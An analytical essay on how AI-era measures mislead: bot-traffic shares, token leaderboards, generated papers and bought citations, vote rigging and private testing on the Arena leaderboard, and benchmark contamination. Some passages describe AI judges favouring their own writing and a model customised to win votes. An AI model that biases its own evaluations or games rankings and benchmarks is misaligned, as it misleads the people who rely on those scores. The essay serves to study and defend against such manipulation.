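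All these figures depend on software that estimates whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare scores each request and counts scores from 1 to 29 as bots and 30 or above as people (*Bot classes*). A "human" request is therefore one that did not look automated enough, and a change in the scoring can change the bots' share even if nobody behaves differently. This may have happened in late September 2026. Bots averaged 35.2% of all requests until 23 September and 39.6% in the last week of the month. TechnologyChecker found that the share jumped on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and suspects that Cloudflare had changed what it classes as automated.

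None of these shares measures the fraction of visitors that are bots. In the crawler example, if 20 people had opened the 100 pages, the crawler would be one visitor out of 21, though it made most of the page requests. Real bot traffic is also concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Anthropic together made about 53% of the requests from bots that Cloudflare had verified. An agent working for one person can also make many requests. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Sandi Besen, an AI researcher at the company, gives the example of a single question to a research agent that sets off about 20 searches.

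Comparing countries also shows the difference between requests and people. In TechnologyChecker's June data, bots made 76.6% of requests in Singapore and 11.8% in Mexico. Singapore is a hub for data centres, where bots run, so its figure does not mean that three-quarters of its internet users are machines.

Subtracting a traffic share from a count of users would be a mistake. Taking 35.5% off Reddit's 57.2 million recipients would wrongly put Reddit at about 37 million, well below the DSA's threshold. The 35.5% is a share of requests across many websites, whereas Reddit's count is an estimate of people on one of them. A few crawlers can make millions of requests to Reddit and add very few recipients, provided that Reddit recognises repeat visits from the same crawler.

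The companies behind these measurements, Cloudflare, Thales and HUMAN Security, all sell protection against bots, and Cloudflare also has a product that lets websites charge crawlers for access. A high share of bots helps sell these products, which is a reason to check what each company counted. But it doesn't justify dismissing the trend, because Cloudflare's less dramatic measure, bots' share of all requests, also rose, from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5% a year later.

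### Token totals as a measure of use

Even a perfect count of users would not show how much they use a system or what they get from it. Measures of activity can give a very different impression from measures of value. Osmonbekov reports that agents issue 70% of the commands that the payments company Stripe receives for a certain kind of data access. In the same article, the research firm PitchBook estimates that agents handle only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work they could plausibly do. Both figures can be true because an agent may issue hundreds of commands during one small job.

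Tokens are a convenient measure of activity because providers already count them. Some employers ranked their staff on token leaderboards by the total number of tokens each person's AI tools read and wrote. Raising one's total for the sake of the ranking is called "tokenmaxxing", and it happened at both Amazon and Meta in 2026.

Running agents in pointless loops is the crudest way to climb a leaderboard, but an engineer can also climb one without trying to. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model typically reads the instructions, the files and everything it has done so far. If the agent starts with c tokens of material and each step adds d more, the number it reads over n steps is

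total = n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2.

If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step and rereads everything each time, a job of 50 steps reads 3.45 million tokens and a job of 100 steps reads 11.9 million. Doubling the steps more than triples the total. Even if everyone is honest, an engineer who gives vague instructions and lets the agent take unnecessary steps can therefore rank far higher by token use than a colleague who describes the same job precisely and finishes in half the steps.

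For a company's board, the total number of tokens used is a good guide to cost, since the provider charges for wasted tokens too, but a poor guide to how widely staff have adopted AI. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees uses a billion tokens in a month, an average of a million each. Everyone might have used about a million, or ten engineers might have used 95 million each and the other 990 employees about 50,000 each, perhaps a few short conversations. The total and the average are the same in both cases, but the median (the amount used by the employee in the middle of the ranking) is about a million in the first case and about 50,000 in the second.

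Tokenmaxxing also has little effect on the median, because competition for the top places inflates the totals of people who were already above it. If a company requires everyone to use AI each week, reluctant employees can comply by asking one throwaway question every Monday, which adds almost nothing to the token total but makes the share of staff who use AI look like 100%. A board that wants to know about adoption should therefore not rely on whichever number the company rewards.

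For an investor in an AI provider, tokens that customers have paid for are real revenue, whatever the customers did with them, but next year's sales are harder to predict. If a provider's paid usage rises from 100 trillion tokens to 130 trillion, the claim that usage grew has a decision margin of 23%. If more than 23% of the new total came from employees trying to climb their company's token-use leaderboard, and there was no such waste before, useful demand has fallen. The wasteful usage could then disappear as soon as the customers drop their leaderboards. Investors cannot detect this from the provider's total, because a token from a pointless loop is billed the same way as one from useful work.

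Token totals are hard to compare across countries or industries because providers' models split text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce different counts. A better model may also finish a job in fewer steps, which lowers the total even though people are getting more done. The share of firms that pay for an AI service is a safer measure of adoption because wasted tokens don't affect it. It is a poor measure of how intensively firms use AI, but token totals can help with that if they cover the same firms and models over time.

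Managers can defend a token leaderboard as a way to get employees to experiment with agents. An employee who has never used an agent cannot know which jobs it does well, and finding out takes some attempts that produce nothing useful. A token target is easy to administer, and employees have to use the tool to meet it. Even an engineer who sets up a pointless loop learns how to start an agent and leave it running. On this view, the wasted tokens are a training expense, and the total doesn't mislead a manager who never expected it to measure output.

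This defence is convincing for people who had not tried the tools, and for the first few weeks. It is much weaker for people at the top of a leaderboard, who already know how to use agents and are mainly learning how to spend more. A company could test it by ending the ranking and checking three months later whether the employees who started using agents because of the ranking still use them for their own work.

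## Citation counts: whether a citation shows that research was read

A research paper ends with a list of the earlier works it cites. Databases count how often each work appears in such lists, and universities and governments use the totals to judge researchers and compare countries. They assume that each citation comes from a researcher who read the earlier work and used it. But authors have always sometimes cited a friend or a paper they had only skimmed. Until recently, someone had to write a paper to add such citations, but a chatbot can now produce one in minutes.

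### The h-index

Many hiring and funding committees summarise a researcher's citations with the h-index, the largest number h for which the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

Suppose a researcher has five papers, with 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 citations. Her h-index is 3, because an h-index of 4 requires four papers with at least 4 citations each and she has only three. One generated paper that cites her fourth paper would raise her h-index to 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 would take six new citations, one for her third paper, two for the fourth and three for the fifth, and three generated papers could supply all six. Her total citations would grow by about a quarter, from 25 to 31, but her h-index would grow by two-thirds.

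This works less well for established researchers, because a generated paper normally adds only one citation to any earlier work. In *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics*, Smarsly (2026) describes a trial in which another researcher published two papers drafted with ChatGPT's help. They contained 50 and 75 references to Smarsly's work. Smarsly's citation total on Google Scholar rose from 2,555 to 2,615 after the first paper appeared there and from 2,629 to 2,715 after the second. Smarsly's h-index stayed at 27 because two extra citations per earlier paper were too few to give 28 papers at least 28 citations each.

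### Generated papers and purchased citations

Google Scholar is more exposed to such papers than databases such as Scopus and Web of Science, which cover selected journals. An independent board reviews journals before Scopus includes them. Google Scholar uses automated crawlers and mainly technical criteria, so anyone can upload a paper for it to find.

To test how far citation counts could be manipulated, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (*Google Scholar is manipulatable*, 2024) invented a researcher at an invented university. They used ChatGPT to generate 20 papers on fake news that cited only the invented researcher's work, and posted them on three preprint sites. Only arXiv kept them out, because it requires new users to have either an email address from a credible institution or an endorsement from another scientist.

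If 20 papers each cite the other 19, they have 380 citations between them and give their author an h-index of 19. The invented researcher's profile showed those totals. Some of the references were to papers that did not exist, but Google Scholar listed and counted those too. One of the sites, Authorea, deleted its copies of the researcher's papers after two weeks, but their citations stayed in the total.

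Ibrahim and colleagues then paid a company $300 for 50 citations to the invented researcher. The citations arrived within 40 days, in five papers. Four of the papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. In two of the five, the text mentioned none of the works in the reference list, which is strong evidence that nobody had used those works.

The trade in citations has continued. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found a WhatsApp advertisement offering 100 citations for $300. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent client whose yearly citations had risen from 135 to 1,223.

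Such purchases are worthwhile only if employers look at citation counts. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed academics at ten leading universities and found that most considered citations when judging candidates. Of those who did, more than 60% relied mainly on Google Scholar. But only 574 of the more than 30,000 people they contacted replied, and people who care about citation counts may have been more likely to answer.

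Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, tried a smaller experiment on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers share papers. They had noticed a group of thin, repetitive papers on AI and computer security that kept citing the same people. They used ChatGPT to generate another such paper, listed invented authors, and cited at least three of the suspect papers. They disclosed on the title page that AI had generated it, but ResearchGate accepted it. The cited papers' citation counts rose within 24 hours. The trial is better evidence that nobody was checking uploads than it is of the size of the effect, for which it is weak evidence because it used a single paper and other uploads could have contributed to the rise.

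*GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, looked for generated papers already in circulation by searching for two phrases typical of ChatGPT's replies, including "as of my last knowledge update". It retrieved 227 papers and judged that 139 involved undisclosed use of ChatGPT or a similar tool. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers.

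The search could find only papers that still contained the phrases, so the 139 papers don't show how common generated papers are. The study also did not establish why people produced them. A student finishing an assignment and a company selling citations may generate similar text, but only the company is trying to raise a citation count.

### Copied papers by invented authors

Around the start of 2026, Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked who had recently cited her work and found a reworded copy of one of her own preprints. She and her co-authors, Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes, began to investigate, as Retraction Watch reports in *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*. The copy was on SSRN, a preprint site for the social sciences and law, and listed six authors who do not exist, three of them with the same university affiliations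 as the real authors. Many of its references had nothing to do with its subject.

A researcher at a Chinese university gained the most from those references. One of his 2025 conference papers had 91 citations, all but four from preprint sites. Liebel opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited it and could not find it in any of their reference lists. He also identified 15 fake papers on SSRN that did cite it, and quickly found the real articles that someone had copied to make them. SSRN has since removed all 15.

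The researcher denies involvement and said he suspected an impersonator. He said he noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked SSRN to remove the papers. The first fake paper also often cited a postgraduate student in Sydney, who said he did not know who had uploaded it and asked SSRN to take it down.

The citation record cannot show whether researchers with suspicious citations are telling the truth about them. Anyone can upload a paper that cites a stranger, and Liebel pointed out that someone could automate this to give a colleague fake citations. If a university punished every researcher with a suspicious profile, people could easily use fake citations to damage their rivals. The university can instead exclude suspicious citations from a promotion decision without knowing who was responsible for them.

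### Invented references and honest help

An invented reference in a real paper is usually the result of carelessness rather than an attempt to inflate citation counts. An author might ask a chatbot for sources and paste in its answer without noticing that one of them does not exist. This distorts citation counts less than generating papers to carry citations does, because the invented reference does not add to any real paper's total.

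A third author might use a chatbot to find papers and polish her English, but read everything she cites. Her citations still show that research was read, even though her paper is AI-assisted. Software that detects generated text could flag all three papers, so an official cannot use it to decide which citations to discount.

Invented references are becoming more common. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. The share that cited a nonexistent paper rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and about one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, put the total at 4,046 invented references out of about 97 million checked,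 or one in 24,000.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reached much higher figures with a different method. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references never match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, but the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. They attributed the later increase to invented references. They estimated that these made up 0.39% of references on arXiv by August 2025, 0.21% on the biology site bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed medical papers. For all of 2025, they estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections.

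Both groups studied PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers, since papers in their sample had about 51 references on average. Topaz and colleagues found invented references in only one paper in 458. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identifier, such as a DOI, and left out about 28 million without one. An invented reference may well have no identifier. As Practical Neurology notes, they also estimated how many of the references they flagged were truly invented, but not how many invented references they missed. Their figure is therefore close to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers more references but assumes that ordinary matching errors did not become more common after 2022.

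AI researchers make these mistakes too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. Half of these papers were from the most recent meeting, EMNLP 2025. In 2026 the organisers of ACL found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 confirmed cases in one conference's 2025 papers and 17 in its 2026 papers.

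Software can look up references, but it makes many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which they had found to be invented or otherwise faulty. The tool that caught the most faulty references found 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Editors who rejected papers because of such a flag would turn away many careful authors.

Real references that nobody read are harder to find than invented ones because they pass a database check. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references had on average 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. If chatbots tend to suggest well-known names and authors cite the suggested papers without reading them, famous researchers will gain citations that are poor evidence of their influence.

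A citation of a real source can also mislead readers about what the source found. Smarsly's review of how widely researchers use AI to write papers cites the Harvard study's finding that about two-thirds of the manuscripts examined contained undisclosed AI text. The review does not mention that the researchers had picked those manuscripts because they contained phrases typical of ChatGPT, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the share of all papers that contain undisclosed AI text.

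### Citation counts in AI policy

Two prominent comparisons of countries' AI research use citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The Critical Technology Tracker, from the think tank Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), ranks countries by how many of the 10% most-cited papers they have. It uses Web of Science and excludes retracted papers, according to ASPI (2024).

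*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published in The Strategist, reports that China led in 69 of 74 technologies in 2021–2025, including natural language processing, where the United States previously held a narrow lead. It warns that Western countries have little time to catch up and cites the results as a reason for Australia to join the European Union's research funding programme. ASPI (2025) lists government departments among the tracker's users.

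The AI Index figures for 2024 show how much false activity it would take to change such a ranking. The threshold for the decision margin here is the runner-up's total, which is assumed to be entirely genuine.

| Claim about 2024 | Figures | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| China had more AI citations than the United States | 20.6% and 12.6% of the world total | 39% |
| China had more AI citations than Europe | 20.6% and 19.5% of the world total | 5% |
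| The United States had more of the 100 most-cited AI publications than China | 46 and 41 | 11% |

No one appears to have measured what share of AI citations come from papers generated in order to cite other work. That share would have to be enormous, and almost entirely in China's favour, to account for China's lead over the United States. But a one-sided error of just over 5%, whether or not AI caused it, would account for China's lead over Europe. OpenAlex listed no author country for 39.3% of AI publications in 2024, so missing data could easily matter more than AI-generated papers.

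Defenders of these rankings can argue that curated databases exclude most of the junk, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results support this. They compared five researchers who had highly suspicious Google Scholar profiles with similar researchers. In their peak year, the suspicious group had 96% fewer citations in Scopus than in Google Scholar, while the others had 43% fewer. This filtering protects ASPI's tracker more than the AI Index, which includes preprints. About a quarter of the AI publications the Index counted for 2024 were in repositories such as arXiv.

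However, curation does not keep out everything. The company that sold citations to Ibrahim and colleagues listed 22 journals where the citations might appear, and said that Scopus covered 14. Richardson found irrelevant citations to the apparent client's work in journals that Web of Science covers, including some from the largest publishers. Database operators remove bad journals, but often only after those journals have published many papers. *Gaming the Metrics* examined 18 universities in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates whose output had grown by up to 965% in about five years. The universities had dense clusters of authors citing one another and an unusually high share of papers in journals that an index later dropped.

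Much of this manipulation can be done without AI. In a 2022 memo, the president of Prince Sultan University in Saudi Arabia referred to a rule that each paper must cite three or four of the university's own publications, according to Retraction Watch's *Editor-in-chief resigns amid probes of alleged citation manipulation, data errors*. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that other Saudi institutions have offered highly cited researchers cash to list the institution as an affiliation. Such a deal can move citations from one country's total to another's even if every citation is genuine.

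Another possible defence is to use field-adjusted measures, which compare a paper only with others from the same field and year. A mathematician then does not look unimportant beside a medical researcher whose colleagues cite far more. These measures correct for different citation habits but not for false citations. Suppose a paper has 15 citations and needs 20 to reach the top 10% of its field. Five purchased citations will put it there, and a package of 100 could do the same for 20 such papers. That could raise a university's rank in a narrow specialty, but it would barely affect a national total in a dataset that, according to The Strategist, contains more than nine million papers.

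A ranking may also mislead when all the citations are real. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy found that 62% of citations to China's most-cited papers came from researchers in China, according to Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's *Intra-China citations could skew rankings*. This makes the total a weaker guide to China's influence abroad, but it does not show that the citations are false, because a country that does so much research will supply many of its own citations.

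Decisions about individuals are much easier to distort than national rankings, because a few generated papers can change a junior researcher's h-index. Smarsly's review describes one study in which about 92% of promotion policies referred to citation measures, and another that linked a higher h-index with more funding. Neither study was specific to AI, but a committee that awards AI safety grants by h-index would face the same problem. The committee could reduce the risk by using a curated database, and further by reading a few of each applicant's papers.

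Citation counts understate companies' role in AI, which is a larger problem for national AI strategy than false activity. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, while their share of notable new models grew. A government that judged countries' AI strength by citations would therefore give too little weight to the companies that build the leading models.

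## Voted leaderboards: whether votes reflect human preference

People often use leaderboards to compare the leading AI models. The best-known one based on votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors see two answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Visitors write their own questions, so leaked test answers are less of a problem than on a fixed benchmark. But the ranking reflects what people prefer only if the votes come from people who compared the answers.

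### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, whose names stay hidden until she has voted. This stops people from voting for a model because they like the company behind it. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count towards the ranking if they are cast after the names appear or in a separate mode where visitors choose the models.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. If the first model has rating A and the second has rating B, then on the usual 400-point scale

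chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each win half of their contests against each other. A model rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above wins 91%. Arena's software calculates the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely, so it can use shared opponents to compare two models that have rarely faced each other.

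Suppose a model wins 50% of its contests against opponents with the same rating. Then suppose that 5% of the votes in its contests always go to it, whatever the answers say. It wins all of those and half of the other 95%, which makes 52.5%. Solving the formula for the difference in ratings gives

400 × log₁₀(0.525/0.475) ≈ 17 points.

A model that would win 60% of its contests on genuine votes gains a little less, about 15 points. If the same 5% of votes were random instead, that model would lose about 4 points. Random votes pull every model towards the middle of the table, which narrows the gaps between models but mostly preserves their order.

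A difference of 17 points is large at the top of the leaderboard. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the scores for 16–22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, followed by two other Gemini 4 models with 1520 and 1513. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511, so another 17 points would have put it first. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

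A lead's decision margin is the share of the leader's votes that would have to be one-sided to produce that lead. The margins below assume that the leader would otherwise win half its contests. They would be slightly larger for a model that would otherwise win more than half.

| Claim about 16–22 November 2026 | Lead in points | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, in second place | 7 | 2% |
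| Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of Muse Wonder, in fourth place | 16 | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model | 39 | 11% |

Arena publishes a margin of error with each score, but the margin covers only random variation. IT之家 reported that in early August the leading model had 1509 points, plus or minus 6, from 17,799 votes. If 5% of those votes (about 890) had been one-sided, the error would have been nearly three times the published margin, and a larger sample with the same share of false votes would not have reduced it.

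Even honest votes often can't determine which model ranks first. Arena gives each model a "rank spread", the range of places consistent with the margins of error. The model in third place in August had 1502 points, plus or minus 4, so its rank spread included first place.

### Who relies on the rankings

Companies cite the rankings to promote their models, and the rankings can also influence funding and the timing of product launches, according to AI Directory's summary of a TechCrunch report. News outlets also cover changes in the lead. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reported that Google had taken the top three places in the text ranking and that the lead had changed hands twice in under two months. It also gave a separate ranking of agents on real tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first and Gemini 4 Argon, second in the text ranking, came eleventh. A company that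 used the text ranking to choose a model for running agents could therefore choose badly even if every vote was honest.

Some readers care more about the long-run trend than about which model leads. Tunguz (2026), in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, used Arena scores from 2023 to 2026 to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. He concluded that open models keep catching up but have not materially led. False votes for one model would have little effect on such a comparison because it covers many models over several years.

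Gamblers have a more direct interest in which company ranks first. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a market on the betting site Polymarket that pays out according to which company's model leads Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Someone with a large bet could profit from false votes even with no connection to an AI company, and the votes would need to escape detection only until noon that day.

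### Two simulations of vote manipulation

Two research groups have estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. Both added simulated votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, so neither affected the real leaderboard.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a dishonest voter can tell with 95% accuracy whether a particular model wrote an answer. Under that assumption, moving a model in the top five up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of the eight cases. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom have fewer votes and were easier to move. Lifting one from 129th place to 125th took 381 votes.

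These figures understate the work involved, because Arena decides which models appear and most contests don't include the one the voter wants to help. To cast those 3,127 votes, the simulated voter went through about 206,000 contests, or 66 for every useful vote. An operator might overlook 3,000 extra votes, but 200,000 extra questions are much harder to hide, which is why limiting how often each user can ask questions is a useful defence.

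Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient strategy. With 20,000 extra votes and certainty about which model wrote each answer, it raised models by about ten places out of 129, compared with four for the simpler approach. The 20,000 figure includes every contest, so it is comparable to the other study's 206,000, not its 3,127. Even 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the gain by only about one place.

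In a more realistic test, Min and colleagues hid the models' names and used 25 models with about 23,000 past votes. Their strategy raised models by an average of about five places when the manipulator had the past voting records, and about three when it had only the public ratings. They also report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank. But the four models they tried to raise started between 11th and 21st place, and a given number of votes has more effect in a pool of 23,000 than in one of millions. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the competition for first place, which is what companies and gamblers care about.

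Both groups also tested defences. Suspending users who kept repeating the same choice removed about 80% of the gain from one simple form of manipulation. Another defence discards votes that contradict the models' past results. Min and colleagues' strategies still raised a model by six or seven places under this defence's strictest setting, compared with nine or ten under its loosest.

The strict setting also discards many honest votes. It removes any vote for the weaker model when past results suggest the stronger one has more than a 70% chance of winning. A model that should win 75% of its contests against a certain opponent would then appear to win all of them, because the filter would remove every honest vote for the opponent.

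Huang and colleagues considered showing users slightly altered ratings to make it easier to catch dishonest voters who copy the public ranking to look normal. Larger alterations made these voters easier to catch but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else. They also concluded that no defence would be likely to stop someone with enough money to hire many people to vote. Such a campaign would involve no automation, but its votes would still not indicate which answer was better.

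### Arena's defences and the search for real cases

Neither study measured how hard it would be to move Arena's ranking today. Arena had bot detection, limits on how fast users could vote and checks for malicious users before it worked with Huang and colleagues. When their paper appeared, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that distinguishes people from bots.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records later changes. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that limits how many votes count on very common questions. The filter removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025 Arena started removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, but did not say how many votes this affected.

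The 10% is not an estimate of fraud, because the filter can also drop honest votes. Thousands of people might ask for a joke or type "hello", and the filter would drop many of their votes even if each person had honestly compared two answers. In January 2026 Arena began to apply its filters more consistently and reported that the rankings barely changed. This suggests that the low-quality votes it can recognise had little effect on the order, but it does not show whether those it cannot recognise affect the order.

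Real people can distort the results too, even when they aren't trying to game them. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. When Arena included these votes in its rankings in May, it added terms to the statistical model to correct for both effects.

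No one appears to have documented a real campaign of automated votes on Arena. Arena said in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have won thousands of dollars in bets by moving the ranking with automated votes. Arena responded that its defences would have stopped such votes. Nobody seems to have independently confirmed either account.

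The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Outsiders see a fraction of the voting data, so Arena alone is well placed to find a campaign, and its filters would miss the most successful campaigns.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A company can also get a misleading score without any false votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Arena's ranking that differed from the one it released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version did much worse when Arena tested it. People may well have preferred the customised version's answers, but its score was a poor guide to the model they could use.

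Later that month, researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that the ranking favoured large companies. As The Decoder reported, the researchers found that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4. They also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models without explanation. In a passage that Willison quotes, the researchers say they learned of the private tests after asking why Arena showed their own model so rarely.

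Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because part of each score is luck. If a company submits ten identical copies of one model, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one score). The August margin of 6 points implies a standard error of about 3, so the best of ten copies would be about 5 points too high. With 1,000 votes per copy, the fewest that Arena accepts, the standard error would be about 13 points and the best copy would be about 20 points too high.

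The researchers estimated that testing ten versions could raise a score by around 100 points. In its published reply, Arena objected that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

The arithmetic supports Arena on the effect of luck. For the best of ten identical copies to gain 100 points, the standard error would have to be about 65 points, several times what Arena's margins imply even after only 1,000 votes. But real versions differ, and if a company picks one that pleases voters more, new votes will not remove its higher score.

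Arena considers this a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the chosen version is also more useful. Meta's customised model is one reason to doubt that it is. Another is an experiment in the paper, reported by The Decoder, in which training on more Arena data improved a model's ranking performance but made it slightly worse on outside benchmarks. Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so it did not measure the effect on human votes.

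Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cohere, which led the research, sells models that compete in the ranking, while Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several unreleased versions under code names, receive the results privately and withdraw any version before its test is complete. If they release a version, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after the release. These later votes reduce the effect of luck, because a version that was lucky in its first 1,000 votes will probably not be lucky in the next 9,000. A 20-point error in the first 1,000 would fall to about 2 points once Arena had combined all 10,000.

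The policy has become stricter about what a company can enter. A developer that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version being released, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for public models. The current version does not mention this option.

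Arena has not adopted two of the researchers' main proposals, a fixed limit on the number of versions each company can test and a public record of every version's score. The public therefore sees the winning version without learning how many others the company tested.

### AI judges

An operator could avoid fake voters by having AI models choose the better answer. Arena already uses AI judges for some narrow tasks. Since October 2026, an AI judge has decided whether a failed command in an agent's work was the agent's own mistake. It replaced simple rules that sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, an Arena study, found that agents evaluate an application better when they use it. In both cases the judge mainly determines whether something works, and a person can check its verdict.

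An AI judge is harder to justify as a substitute for human preference, partly because models tend to favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to score their own summaries of news articles above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger. The models tested are now old, so the study is better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in current judges.

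Even a mild preference for its own answers could change an AI judge's place in a close ranking. If the judge chose its own answer in 55% of contests against equally good answers, its rating would be about 35 points too high, twice the effect of the 5% of false votes in the earlier example. Min and colleagues note that an answer's length and position can also sway AI judges. The effect of position is fairly easy to correct by showing each pair in both orders.

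An operator could exclude each judge from contests involving its own company's models. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the other judges might still favour answers that resemble their own. If several companies had trained their models on similar data, the judges could agree with one another and still disagree with most people.

Human votes can carry the same bias. A visitor to Arena who cannot decide between two long answers might paste both into a chatbot and vote for the one it recommends. Her vote then reflects the chatbot's preference, and bot detection is unlikely to remove it because she is a real person with a normal account.

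## Benchmarks: whether a test is still new to the model

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, such as 500 programming problems, so false votes cannot change the result. But the score is useful only if it predicts how well the model will do on similar tasks outside the set.

Suppose a French teacher has taught 2,000 words and tests a pupil on 50 of them. If the pupil gets 40 right, he probably knows about 1,600 of the 2,000. But if he saw the 50 words the night before, his score is evidence only that he learned those words. A benchmark score has the same weakness when the model was exposed to the answers before the test.

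Let c be the share of questions whose answers reached the model, and g the resulting gain in accuracy on those questions. Then

inflation of the score = c × g.

If the answers to 3% of the questions leaked, the score can be at most 3 points too high, and only if the model would otherwise have got all of those questions wrong. If it would have answered two-thirds of them correctly anyway, the score is at most 1 point too high. The error in the score can therefore be small even when the leak rate is high.

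A model can get a test's answers from its training data, a web search during the test, or traces that earlier AI agents left on the web.

### Test material in training data

Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, some of which contains test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching such text for exact phrases, found that the questions got there in several ways. Some benchmarks had taken their questions from the web. Online quizzes and other benchmarks had reused existing questions, and blogs and papers had quoted questions as examples. In a large majority of the contaminated entries, the exact question appeared together with its answer.

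AI makes it easy to produce more copies of a benchmark's contents. A student who is stuck on a benchmark problem may ask a chatbot to solve it and post the solution on a forum. Researchers also publish what AI agents write during tests. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) released their agents' complete logs so that others could check them, and warned that shared logs can spread a benchmark's contents beyond the original source. A crawler gathering training data may later collect both the forum solution and the logs. A developer who searches the training data for the exact wording of each question will miss a solution that rewords the question.

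Some benchmarks include a unique string of characters as a marker, so that developers can find copies and exclude them from training. Han and colleagues found copies without this marker, and found that someone had removed it from copies of two benchmarks.

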